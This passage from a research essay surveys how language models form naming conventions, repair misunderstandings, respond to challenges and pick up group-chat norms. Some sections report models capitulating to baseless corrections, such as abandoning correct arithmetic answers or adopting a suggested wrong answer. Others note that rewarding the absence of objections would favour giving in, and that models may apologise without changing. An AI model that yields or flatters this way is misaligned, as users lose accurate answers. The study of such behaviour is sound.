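| Success alone | The longest over the other three | Each of the three that work over "figure", with no preference among them |
| Low cost alone | "Figure" over the other three | "Figure" over the other three |
| Success and low cost | The longest over the other three | "Ice skater" over the other three |

None of these preferences refers to an earlier round, and no rule requires the speaker to shorten its messages over time. Under the combined rule, the speaker's messages get shorter because the shared history makes shorter messages work.

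Vaduguru and colleagues tested the speakers with human listeners on images the models had not seen in training. Each listener played one game with the speaker trained on both measures and one with a comparison speaker. After exclusions, 126 games with photographs and 120 with tangrams remained. With photographs, messages from the speaker trained on both measures shrank by 41% over the game, while success rose by 16%. With tangrams, its messages shrank by 29% and success rose by 27%. By the last round, listeners also responded faster to this speaker than to the others.

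The speaker trained on success alone lengthened its messages by about 7% over the game. It guided listeners to the right image more often than the speaker trained on both measures, but its messages were much longer. It also tended to repeat whole messages from earlier rounds. The researchers tested the speaker trained on low cost alone with just one listener, GPT-5-mini. With photographs, that listener's accuracy dropped almost to chance (25% with four images).

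Hawkins and colleagues argued in 2021 that reinforcing whatever works could not explain why people's descriptions get shorter, because a speaker whose long description works becomes more likely to use it again. The experiment's result for success alone supports this earlier argument, since a pair can score very well on success without ever settling on a short name. Similarly, a captioning system can score well on accuracy without being able to defend a caption.

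Preference training, which is known to make responses longer, may partly explain the verbosity of ordinary assistants. But the tangram games included a base model without preference training, and it did not form conventions either.

### Shared words without shared history

Two models may use the same words because they have agreed on them or because they would have used them anyway. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, June 2026) distinguishes these possibilities by comparing real pairs with artificial ones.

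Forty-five pairs of GPT-5 agents played a tangram game that 42 human pairs had played before. The game used 20 coloured pieces on a board, and the partners swapped roles after every correct guess. The agents could see everything they had seen and written in earlier rounds, and nobody told them to be brief. They succeeded in 95% of rounds, compared with 99.8% for the human pairs.

People became more efficient over the session, and the agents did not. The human pairs needed 3.93 turns per correct guess over their first 20 rounds, but 2.56 over the whole session. The agents needed about two turns throughout. Late in the session, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the agents still used about 90% as many. One human label was "the batman", while one agent's description began with a "lime-green three-pronged crown" and went on to mention a rectangle and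 its notch.

To build an artificial pair, Wang and colleagues matched a round from one real pair with a round from another in which the speakers described the same shape at a similar point in their session. They also matched the number of turns and the outcome as closely as they could. The speakers in an artificial pair had all talked about the shape before, but not to each other. If shared wording comes from a pair's own history, the artificial pairs should have much less of it.

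Among people, the odds that a turn contained an expression used by both partners were 6.85 times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. Among the agents, the average share of such turns was about 98% in both kinds of pair, and the data are compatible with no difference (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.61). Agents in the artificial pairs had never exchanged a word but still described the shapes in much the same terms, presumably because they were copies of one model. High overlap between two agents is therefore not evidence that they have formed a pact about what to call the shapes.

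The agents may still have had some pacts. Their turns averaged about 59 tokens, against seven for people, and almost any text of that length will contain some shared expression. With 98% of turns already counted, shared history could hardly have raised the figure. The number of groups of shared expressions per round had more room to rise, and it was about 3.4 for real agent pairs and 2.2 for artificial ones. The comparison is rough because the real sessions were longer and gave expressions more chances to recur, but it suggests that history may have had some influence. Wang and colleagues describe the influence as marginal.

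The agents also had little opportunity to form pacts. A session ended as soon as an agent revealed the tag that identified the target, so agent pairs mentioned each piece only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. Wang and colleagues reply that people already shorten their descriptions at the second mention, while the agents barely did. This answers the objection well for shortening, and the finding that agents barely shorten their descriptions is convincing for GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, and the same comparison at the second mention would work for them.

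### Copying a user's style

Models do adapt to the person they are talking to in other ways. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen models take over one speaker's part in existing conversations from radio interviews, film scripts and a collection of everyday dialogues. They compared each response with the other speaker's previous turn in length, function words, proper nouns and the share of new words. For length, the score was

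1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two turns. A reply of 20 words to a message of 10 scores 0.67, and a reply of 10 words scores 1.

The models' responses generally resembled the previous turn more than a randomly chosen response did. They also resembled it more than the replaced human response did in 62.5% of comparisons for length and 79.2% for the reuse of words. Responses from larger models and those trained to follow instructions resembled the previous turn less on most measures, which usually made them more like people's responses.

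Copying of this kind doesn't require any agreement, though it can look like cooperation. A model that kept to a pact would say "the ice skater" again ten turns later, even if the user's last message had been long and formal, whereas a model that only matched the style of that message would answer at length. The two tendencies can therefore have opposite effects, and a high score for convergence on style is weak evidence of whether a model and its user have settled on a name.

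### Participation or a new objective

The speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained does some of what a participant does. It drops details that are no longer needed and mostly reuses its earlier words. A sceptic can say that it has merely learned to conform to a different objective, since the researchers rewarded it for short messages that worked.

This argument is hasty because it would apply to people too. Human speakers also want to be understood and to save effort, and in the account of Hawkins and colleagues, these aims are most of what they need to form a pact. The origin of a disposition does not settle whether it amounts to participation in a norm. As with Sellars's child, that depends on what the speaker can do with the norm after acquiring it.

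The training experiments leave out the listener's side of the agreement. A human matcher could hesitate over "the rabbit" and get a better description. The people who played with the trained speaker could only click on an image, so they could not reject a name, propose another or ask why the speaker had chosen it. In the experiments with photographs, the speaker also always chose its most probable next word, so two listeners who saw the same images in the same order and made the same guesses would have heard the same names. A pact in Brennan and Clark's sense involves more than adapting to a record of right and wrong guesses.

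The experiments therefore give partial evidence about whether the systems keep to a revision, and none about whether they give reasons or raise challenges. A fairer test would let the listener talk and, as in the gardening conversation, object, sometimes with a good reason and sometimes without one. Later, the listener could use "the ice skater" for the wrong figure. A speaker that treated the name as a norm would point out the mistake, while one that had only learned to produce short, successful messages might adopt the new use without comment.

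The objective also does not account for what a speaker may owe the listener beyond identifying the right object. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model trained to achieve its goal in as few words as possible might recommend a product and omit something important about it. A tangram game has no important information to omit, so success and brevity cover nearly everything that matters.

### What remains after the conversation

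Hua and Artzi illustrate pacts with a patient at home who at first asks a nurse for the back pain medicine in the small blue bottle. After a week, the patient just asks for the "back meds". The pact is temporary, but it lasts from one day to the next.

The trained models' tendency to shorten descriptions is stored in their parameters, so they bring it to every new game. A particular name, like a definition agreed in conversation, is lost when the model no longer has the record of the game. The model then has to start again from a long description, even with the same partner. With a new partner, starting from a long description is the right thing to do, and people do the same.

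In Hawkins and colleagues' terms, the record of the game serves as the speaker's beliefs about one partner, and the model's parameters serve as beliefs about the community. People update both as they talk, but the models in these experiments update only the record. Even after a name had worked with a hundred listeners, they would be no more likely to use it with the next. In 2020, researchers updated a much smaller model's parameters during a reference game, and conventions did form. A developer who did this with an assistant that serves many people at once would also have to prevent one patient's name for something, such as "back meds", from appearing in another patient's conversation.

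## Repair and clarification in conversations with chat assistants

The people who played reference games with trained models could only click on an image, whereas listeners in ordinary conversation say so when they have trouble understanding. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) measured how often they do this, using recordings of informal conversation among families and friends in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled a problem with what someone had just said 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

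Nearly all the signals were one of three kinds, and all three occurred in every language. A listener can say "Huh?", which doesn't specify the problem; ask a question such as "Who?", which locates it; or offer an interpretation for the speaker to confirm, such as "She had a boy?" Saying "Huh?" takes the listener the least effort, but people generally choose the most specific signal they can, and they become more specific if a first attempt fails. This keeps the total effort of repair low, and the signal and solution together are on average no longer than the remark they fix.

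Requests for clarification are a narrower category, and their frequency varies with the task. *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) cites rates of 4% to 6% of turns in earlier dialogue collections and reports 6.5% in a collection where one person carries out another's instructions. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) reports that 3.1% of utterances were clarification questions in 100 dialogues between people playing a building game.

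### Repair in language learning

Children encounter repair almost as soon as they start to talk. In abstracts collected in SOAS GLOCAL's *Eve Vivienne Clark*, the linguist Eve Clark argues that repair guides how children learn a language. When a child says "I falled" and an adult answers "You fell?", the contrast shows the child where the error is, and the adult's version supplies the conventional form. Adults also often respond to errors in word choice.

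A transcript in *Reference as an Interactive Achievement* shows how insistently a parent can seek repair. A German mother and her 22-month-old are looking at a picture book. She asks what they have there, and the child makes an unintelligible sound. She asks again, and they don't go on with the book until the child says "Tasse" (mug). When the child then garbles the word for the hearts on the mug, the mother supplies it. A model has no conversational partner to prompt or correct it in this way during its initial training on text.

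In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained very small language models on up to 10 million words of speech addressed to children. They also trained reward models on real transcripts to predict how a caregiver would react to an utterance. They then used reinforcement learning to make a language model less likely to produce, for example, the kind of sentence that draws a "what?" from a parent.

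That reward raised the estimated probability that a generated sentence was grammatical by 5.0 percentage points for models trained on a million words, and by 3.1 points for those trained on 10 million. Rewarding sentences that caregivers would acknowledge with "okay" or "yeah" had no significant effect. Rewarding sentences whose structure a caregiver would reuse produced the largest gains, 7.7 and 6.0 points respectively.

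So a learner can get information about correct usage from listeners' reactions without explicit correction, which gives some support to Schlangen's emphasis on interaction. But although the models produced fewer errors, none of the caregiver rewards reliably improved their ability to tell a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The experiment also tested grammar, not word meanings, and used a reward model's predictions in place of real caregivers' reactions.

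### Grounding acts in early chat models

Conversational grounding is how speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. It is separate from the grounding Schlangen discussed, which connects words to things. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) counts three kinds of acts that contribute to conversational grounding: clarification requests, which check what someone meant; follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the listener has understood; and acknowledgments, such as "I see" or "I understand".

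The study used 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each point where the supporter, teacher or persuader had spoken, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote its own next message. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in the original messages and GPT-3.5's.

| Conversations | Act | Share of people's messages | Share of GPT-3.5's messages |
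|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| | Acknowledgment | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| | Clarification request | 3.1% | 0% |
| English lessons | Follow-up question | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| | Acknowledgment | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| | Clarification request | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Appeals for charity | Follow-up question | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| | Acknowledgment | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| | Clarification request | 0.3% | 0% |

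On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain such an act, and they rarely contained one at the same points. Chance-corrected agreement between the model and people averaged 0.11 for follow-up questions and practically zero for clarification requests. Agreement between two people in the same position about when to ask was about 0.38.

To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, in two stages and tested it along the way. The first stage, training on demonstrations, made no difference to its agreement with people. During the second, preference training, agreement fell steadily for all three acts. The number of acts changed less consistently. Follow-up questions in emotional support fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, but acknowledgments rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. In a separate family of models trained on human preferences, the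 three acts combined became 7.0% less frequent with one training algorithm and 12.1% less frequent with another. These results are better evidence that preference training disrupts the timing of these acts than that it always reduces their number.

Preference data may explain why chat assistants seldom ask clarifying questions. In the collection used to train Mistral, 18.4% of the rejected responses contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. Shaikh and colleagues point out that such data compare single replies. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter without naming the job. One reply is a complete letter with plausible details, and the other asks which job it is for. The rater can see that asking delays the letter, but never sees the better letter that the question would have made possible.

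Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask more questions did not solve the problem. It then asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its emotional support messages, far more than people did, and the few clarification requests it added still did not come at the points where people made them.

### Who does the repair in real conversations

Those experiments put a model into conversations between other people. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) instead studied logs of people using ChatGPT's underlying models and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these logs with MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the messages, and it was fairly accurate on a sample they had labelled by hand.

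Users did most of the repair. Corrections and rewordings of an earlier request made up about 23% of users' messages to the chatbots, compared with about 7% when the assistant was human. In the ChatGPT logs, 10.7% of sessions began with the user retrying a request from the previous half hour. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. The chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% if the user's previous message had also dealt with one.

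The chatbots asked users for clarification in 2% of their turns, and users asked the chatbots in 6%. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked in only 2% of their turns, which suggests that the difference, which Shaikh and colleagues present as a deficit in the models, arises partly because chatbots' answers need so much clarifying. This comparison is loose because the human assistants were handling simpler requests. Follow-up questions are more convincing evidence of a deficit. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. The chatbots said more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, and the human assistants did so in 5%.

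The same researchers built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in the ChatGPT logs. A forecasting model predicted what the user would do next. The assistant was supposed to ask a clarifying question first if the model predicted a correction or a request for clarification, ask a follow-up question if it predicted a follow-up, and otherwise just answer.

The models tested, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They were right 96% of the time when they only had to answer, but 2% of the time otherwise, because they almost never asked questions. Adding an instruction to ask whenever a forecasting model predicted trouble raised a small Llama model's accuracy to 54%.

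This is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that always asked a clarifying question would score about 50%. The benchmark draws about equally on four kinds of request, and two of them call for such a question. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. For example, the benchmark counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, although a list of common causes would be a reasonable reply. The benchmark is good evidence that these models rarely asked clarifying questions, but the debatable answers make it weaker evidence about when they should have.

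### Noticing that something is missing

Missing information makes a clearer test, because any answer is then a guess. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that accept speech, using recordings in which silence or noise replaced the part containing the answer. A model scored 100 for asking about the missing part, 50 for a general refusal such as "I don't know" and 0 for anything else.

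On short conversational questions, Gemini 2.5 answered 99.5% of the intact recordings correctly and averaged 63.0 for repair on the damaged ones, while GPT-4o scored 91.5% and 25.4. On longer recordings, Gemini 2.5 was again more accurate than GPT-4o (65.7% against 43.8%), but its repair score was much lower (11.2 against 36.2). Ranking the two models by accuracy on the longer recordings would therefore put them in the wrong order for anyone who wants a model to ask when it has not heard.

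Text models also often give numerical answers to arithmetic problems that have no answer. In one such problem, Faye puts −6 crayons in each of 16 rows, and the model has to work out how many crayons she has. A person would probably say "minus six?", but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −96. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) report this example in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*. They gave five models 2,600 unanswerable problems and 2,511 answerable ones. The models got 85% to 98% of the answerable problems right, but every model gave a number for at least 55% of the unanswerable ones.

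### Resisting and yielding

Lachenmaier and colleagues then challenged every answer in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure its particular answer was correct, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was not the correct answer to any of the problems. The table shows the results for the answerable problems, with a range where the result depended on the challenge.

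| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers lost after a challenge | Wrong answers corrected after a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 0.5–0.8% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 0.3–3.0% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 1.7–2.0% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 95% | 31–43% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 8–37% | up to 62% |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their answers, whether right or wrong. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes but also abandoned many correct answers. Out of 1,000 answerable problems, it would initially get about 950 right. After being asked "Are you sure?", it would lose about 410 of those correct answers and gain at most 35 new ones.

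Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the word "second-guesser" in the paper's title suggests. When challenged, it changed more than 40% of its wrong answers but only about 2% of its right ones. Many of the changes led to another wrong answer, and it had only about 50 wrong answers to begin with, but this is roughly what one would want from someone rechecking their work. It did much worse on the unanswerable problems. When the researchers suggested 36 as the answer, it gave that answer in 43% of cases (1,127 times), while GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt the suggestion. A model can therefore stand by answers it can calculate but yield when it has no calculation to check, which is worrying for disputes about words because calculation can seldom settle them.

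Developers have since released newer models, so these figures do not describe the assistants of late 2026. The study also had no human comparison group. Its main limitation as a test of participation is that none of the challenges included a reason to doubt the answer. "Are you sure?" contains no argument to assess, so the right response is to check the answer.

### A valid and an invalid correction

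Suppose a user is cooking for a vegetarian guest, and an assistant recommends mushroom risotto with Parmesan as a vegetarian dish. The user might object that traditional Parmesan contains rennet from calves' stomachs, or that mushrooms are fungi and not plants.

The fact about rennet counts against the assistant's description, but the fact about fungi is irrelevant to it, because "vegetarian" excludes food that comes from killing animals and does not require food to be a plant. Both objections state true facts about an ingredient, and the user could make them with equal confidence.

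An assistant that treats the norm as a reason should withdraw the claim about Parmesan and suggest a cheese made without animal rennet. It should keep the mushrooms and explain why. It might also say that some vegetarians do eat Parmesan and ask whether this guest does, a clarification request that would be worth the user's time. If the user only asked "Are you sure?", the assistant should recheck the ingredients and might notice the rennet itself.

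A stubborn assistant keeps both ingredients, and a capitulating one drops both. Their behaviour is opposite, but neither depends on what the user said. A simple score makes this visible:

sensitivity to grounds = P(revises | valid correction) − P(revises | invalid correction).

The stubborn assistant scores 0 − 0 = 0, the capitulating one scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that responds correctly to both objections scores 1. A test with only one kind of correction cannot tell all three apart. The capitulating assistant would get full marks if every correction were valid, and the stubborn one would if every correction were invalid. A test meant to measure only sycophancy could therefore reward stubbornness.

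### Keeping to a correction

The assistant should also remember the rennet when the user asks for a pasta dish ten minutes later. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this by having 40 people each solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner saw a target pattern of four pieces and told the other, who had 24 pieces, what to place where. The same pieces came back in four successive puzzles. The person gave the instructions in half the sessions, and the model gave them in the rest.

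Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles. In one exchange, the model placed a cream-coloured piece and the person told it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle the model placed the piece unrotated, and the person had to repeat the instruction. Poelitz and colleagues count this as a failure to update after a repair. The case is not quite clear, since the new pattern might have needed a different orientation, but the model could have asked. In another exchange the model was the instructor, and the person asked whether a placement was right. The model replied that it could not see the board and went on to the next piece without asking for a description.

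The pairs solved more puzzles when the instructor could see the other partner's board. Human pairs usually ask and correct each other more when they lose a shared view, but these pairs did so less and left mistakes uncorrected. GPT-4.1 is an older model and the study was small, so the result is more useful as a demonstration of the method. The method could also test the rennet case if the experimenter gave the model a reason for the correction and then waited.

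### What clarifying questions do to users

Chat assistants can also go wrong when they do ask for clarification. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models' clarifying questions are often generic, and that models ask more and more of them as a conversation goes on, whereas people usually give up after one or two attempts. Even well-chosen questions have a drawback that had received little attention until Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied it in an experiment with 180 people, reported in *Is That Clear?*.

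Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or renting an apartment. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The researchers had prepared all the assistant's answers in advance. One of the three answers met every requirement in the participant's instructions, and each of the other two broke one. For example, an answer might suggest a lock that the participant could install without help but that would take two weeks to arrive, when it had to be in place within one.

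| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The people who had answered questions were more satisfied, felt that the assistant understood them better, and were more willing to accept whatever it proposed. The gap between their acceptance of correct and faulty answers was 24 percentage points, almost the same as the 22 points without questions, so they were hardly better at telling the two apart. Part of the increase in acceptance is reasonable, because the answers now fitted their stated preferences. But they accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. People seem to have concluded that because the assistant had asked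 about one aspect of a topic, it had taken care of the rest.

Users do most of the repair in conversations with chat assistants. A clarifying question prevents some misunderstandings, but it can also make the user less likely to catch the errors that remain. In human conversation, a good question is evidence that someone is paying attention, but an assistant can ask one and then ignore a requirement the user had already stated.

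### Rewarding the whole conversation

If rating single replies discourages questions, an obvious remedy is to rate what happens later. Suppose that an assistant's most likely interpretation of a request is right with probability *p*. A completed task is worth 1, asking a question costs the user 0.1, and a wrong guess, which the user has to notice and correct, costs 0.4. These values are invented. Over the whole conversation, the expected rewards are

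answering at once: 1 − 0.4(1 − *p*)

asking first: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

Answering at once is worth 0.84 at *p* = 0.6, so the assistant should ask, and 0.96 at *p* = 0.9, so it should answer. Asking and answering are worth the same at *p* = 0.75. Training with this kind of reward therefore teaches a model to ask selectively, whereas a general instruction to ask more questions did not make GPT-3.5 selective. A rater who sees only the next reply gives the question no credit for the better answer it leads to, and may prefer the guess even at *p* = 0.6.

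In 2023, Shaikh and colleagues recommended training reward models on several steps of interaction, and in 2025 they suggested using their forecasting model as a reward. Liu and colleagues' caregiver rewards are a step in this direction, since they depend on how a listener would react. Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Wu and others (2025) in which models that were adapted to do more conversational grounding collaborated better with people.

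Assistants have begun to ask more clarifying questions. Zheng and colleagues point to documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic that describes such questions, and Poelitz and colleagues mention that Microsoft's Copilot Researcher asks some before it starts work. This narrows the gap in how often assistants ask, at least in those products. These reports do not establish that the questions come at the right moments, or that training on whole conversations is responsible, because developers can also build a question into a product or instruct the model to ask. Running RIFTS and the repair experiment on the leading models of late 2026 would show how much of the gap remains, and comparing versions of one model with and without training on whole conversations would show what that training contributed.

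Much also depends on how developers measure a good conversation. If they use the user's satisfaction at the end, Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the reward would favour asking questions even when the answer that follows is faulty. If they count the absence of further objections as success, the assistant can earn the reward most quickly by giving in. A user who thinks mushrooms are not vegetarian will be content once the assistant has removed them from the risotto. To discourage this, the reward must depend on whether the user's correction was valid. A program can judge that for arithmetic, but judging a correction about "vegetarian" requires knowing the norm and the reasons behind it, and two competent judges may disagree about what counts as a "weed".

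## Local norms in group chats and in populations of models

Groups develop their own norms for talking, in addition to norms that are roughly the same everywhere, such as the standard for using the word "vegetarian". In one office chat, people answer a question directly, while in another they point to the document that contains the answer. Nobody writes these norms down, so newcomers usually have to work them out from what other members do and how they react. Some experiments put a model in the newcomer's position. Others start with a population of models that share no norm and test whether one appears.

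### Inferring a norm from a transcript

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested eight models on 38 invented group chats. Each chat has 20 to 34 messages, two or three of which follow a local norm without stating it. The last message calls for a reply, which the model writes as a member of the group. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges whether the reply follows the norm.

In one chat between software engineers, the hidden norm is to answer basic questions by pointing to a resource. Marcus asks for the command that makes a build skip its cache, and Chloe tells him which section of which file explains it. Later Javi asks for the passing score in a certification exam, and Elena refers him to the certification website. When Elena asks what time a rollout starts, Javi refers her to the release calendar. Finally, Javi asks which category the education stipend falls under. Gemini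 3.1 Pro, told that the chat might contain a norm, followed it by replying that the HR wiki covered this. Qwen2.5-72B, given no such hint, named a category, which the judge counted as a breach.

Other chats have norms such as answering yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no", deflecting praise, or greeting bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm. The researchers discarded any chat where a Gemini model followed the norm in answering the last message without having seen the demonstrations. In the remaining chats, an assistant's usual manners are therefore seldom enough to satisfy the norm.

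Each model received four prompts:

- The naive prompt asks only for the next message.
- The elicitor-only prompt tells the model to reply to the last message and use the rest to understand the situation.
- The style-adaptation prompt also mentions the group's tone, relationships and local habits.
- The norm-informed prompt mentions that the conversation may contain a repeated local pattern or norm.

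The table shows the percentage of chats in which at least two of a model's three replies followed the norm.

| Model | Naive | Elicitor-only | Style adaptation | Norm-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 84.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 36.8 |
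| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 23.7 |

Mentioning tone and habits made no difference on average, but mentioning a possible norm helped two models a great deal and the rest much less or not at all. The scores are imprecise because there were only 38 chats. For example, the 95% interval for Gemini's 84.2% runs from 71.1% to 94.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged its own replies, but a person who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 85 and was more lenient than the judge. Rescoring everything with Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same overall pattern.

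During development, the researchers also tried telling models to find earlier messages like the last one and imitate the replies to them. Scores could then come close to 100%. Models can evidently copy the pattern when told to, but most of them don't otherwise treat it as relevant to their own reply.

This failure may not always be a mistake. Nobody in the engineers' chat objects to a direct answer, and a colleague who told Javi the category might well be thanked. Three similar replies in a long conversation establish a regularity at most. Winiarek and colleagues report no scores for people, so we don't know how many human newcomers would have followed the pattern. The scoring also counts dissent as failure, since a model that recognised the norm of sarcastic enthusiasm but chose to be kind would score the same as one that missed the norm.

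A high score therefore shows that a model can conform to a norm it has inferred from a few examples, which is more flexible than anything a captioning system does. The task involves none of the five tests of participation, because the model writes one message and nobody replies.

### Responding to the group's disapproval

Two of the same researchers had already built *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), a benchmark in which the group does reply. The model under test joins three or four other members, all played by Gemini 3 Flash, who know the hidden norm and punish breaches of it. They may add a disapproving emoji, ignore the message, make an indirect remark, change the subject, parody the offender or say outright what was wrong. Six models each took part in 1,000 conversations of up to eight turns.

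Jacniacki and Bilski measured how often a model made a repair within three turns of a sanction, for example by apologising, retracting or changing its tone. They also counted how many times other members had demonstrated the norm before the model's first breach, and correlated this with the share of its later actions that were breaches. A negative correlation means that models exposed to more demonstrations broke the norm less often after their first breach.

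| Model | Sanctioned conversations with a repair | Correlation of demonstrations with later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Only the first two correlations differ clearly from zero. Across the models, direct criticism led to a repair 80.4% of the time, and mocking imitation did so 61.4% of the time. The norms came in opposing pairs, so a model could not do well on both norms in a pair just by keeping to its usual manner. Models complied 99.3% of the time when the group used first names, but only 64.3% of the time when it used formal address.

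The repair rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a model would have changed its tone without a sanction. Nearly every breach drew a sanction, so there are almost no unsanctioned breaches to compare with. In one published example of this difficulty, the norm was to answer factual questions in a word or a line, and Claude Opus 4.7 explained in a sentence why a test would miss a bug. Another member moved on without responding, which the judge labelled a sanction. The later message that the judge labelled a repair was slightly longer than the breach.

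An apology also counts as a repair, whatever the model does next. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) warns that language models may apologise and promise to change without changing what they do. The correlation with later breaches avoids this problem because it is based on what the model does, and it is the closest the benchmark comes to testing whether a model keeps to a revision.

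Testing separately whether a model revises on good grounds requires invalid objections as well as valid ones, as with the corrections to the vegetarian menu. The other members sanction the model for breaking the norm, but some could also mock it for a message that followed the norm. A participant would then stand by the message or ask what was wrong with it.

### Telling a norm from a habit

A newcomer also has to know which of a group's practices are required. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a small model joins two others to answer difficult exam questions. The other two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they reply "No response."

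Newcomers that had only a record of earlier rounds mostly failed to learn the rule, even when a much stronger model wrote their messages. They did better with an added component that analyzed the members' messages and edited the newcomer's own. Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the norm was to include a particular symbol, but members also habitually used another symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The component described all four as required by the norm.

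A further experiment limited messages to 200 words, and some members had habits that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The models' accuracy and compliance both fell steeply, and Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the habits until they had no words left for the answer or the norm. By contrast, earlier research found that preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback for them.

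This is a failure to distinguish a norm from a regularity. At least some of the necessary evidence was available, since messages were refused when they broke the norm, not when they lacked a member's quirk. Components that compared accepted messages with refused ones copied fewer habits, but still copied some. *LoSoNA* would not detect this weakness, because it gives credit for following the demonstrated pattern without testing whether the model can separate the norm from members' harmless habits.

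### The naming game

Creating a convention is a different task from joining a group that already has one. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports the best-known experiment on how language models create conventions. It uses the naming game, which researchers had previously run with people and with simple simulated agents. Players change partners during the game, whereas in a reference game the same two partners meet repeatedly.

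The standard population had 24 copies of one model. At each step, the software paired two copies at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each copy could see its last five interactions and had to maximise its own score. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a population.

At first, about one meeting in ten produces a match. An agent that matches nearly always keeps its letter, and one that fails to match usually switches to another. Once a letter becomes slightly more common than the rest, its users match more often and so keep it, while other agents meet it more often and adopt it. With three of the four models, the whole population agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds, while the fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, although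 no agent was trying to bring it about.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeated the game with other models. Every model that reached agreement did so at least twice as fast as the classical simulated agents, which needed a median of 2,076 interactions. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did not reach agreement in one of its three runs.

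### Collective bias

Some letters won far more often than others, although all were equally good. This happened even with models whose first choices showed no detectable preference.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. Now suppose that one agent has had a success with Q, another has had a success with M, and they meet and fail to match. The first switches to M with probability 0.936. The second stays with M with probability 0.159. The expected number of the two choosing M next time is

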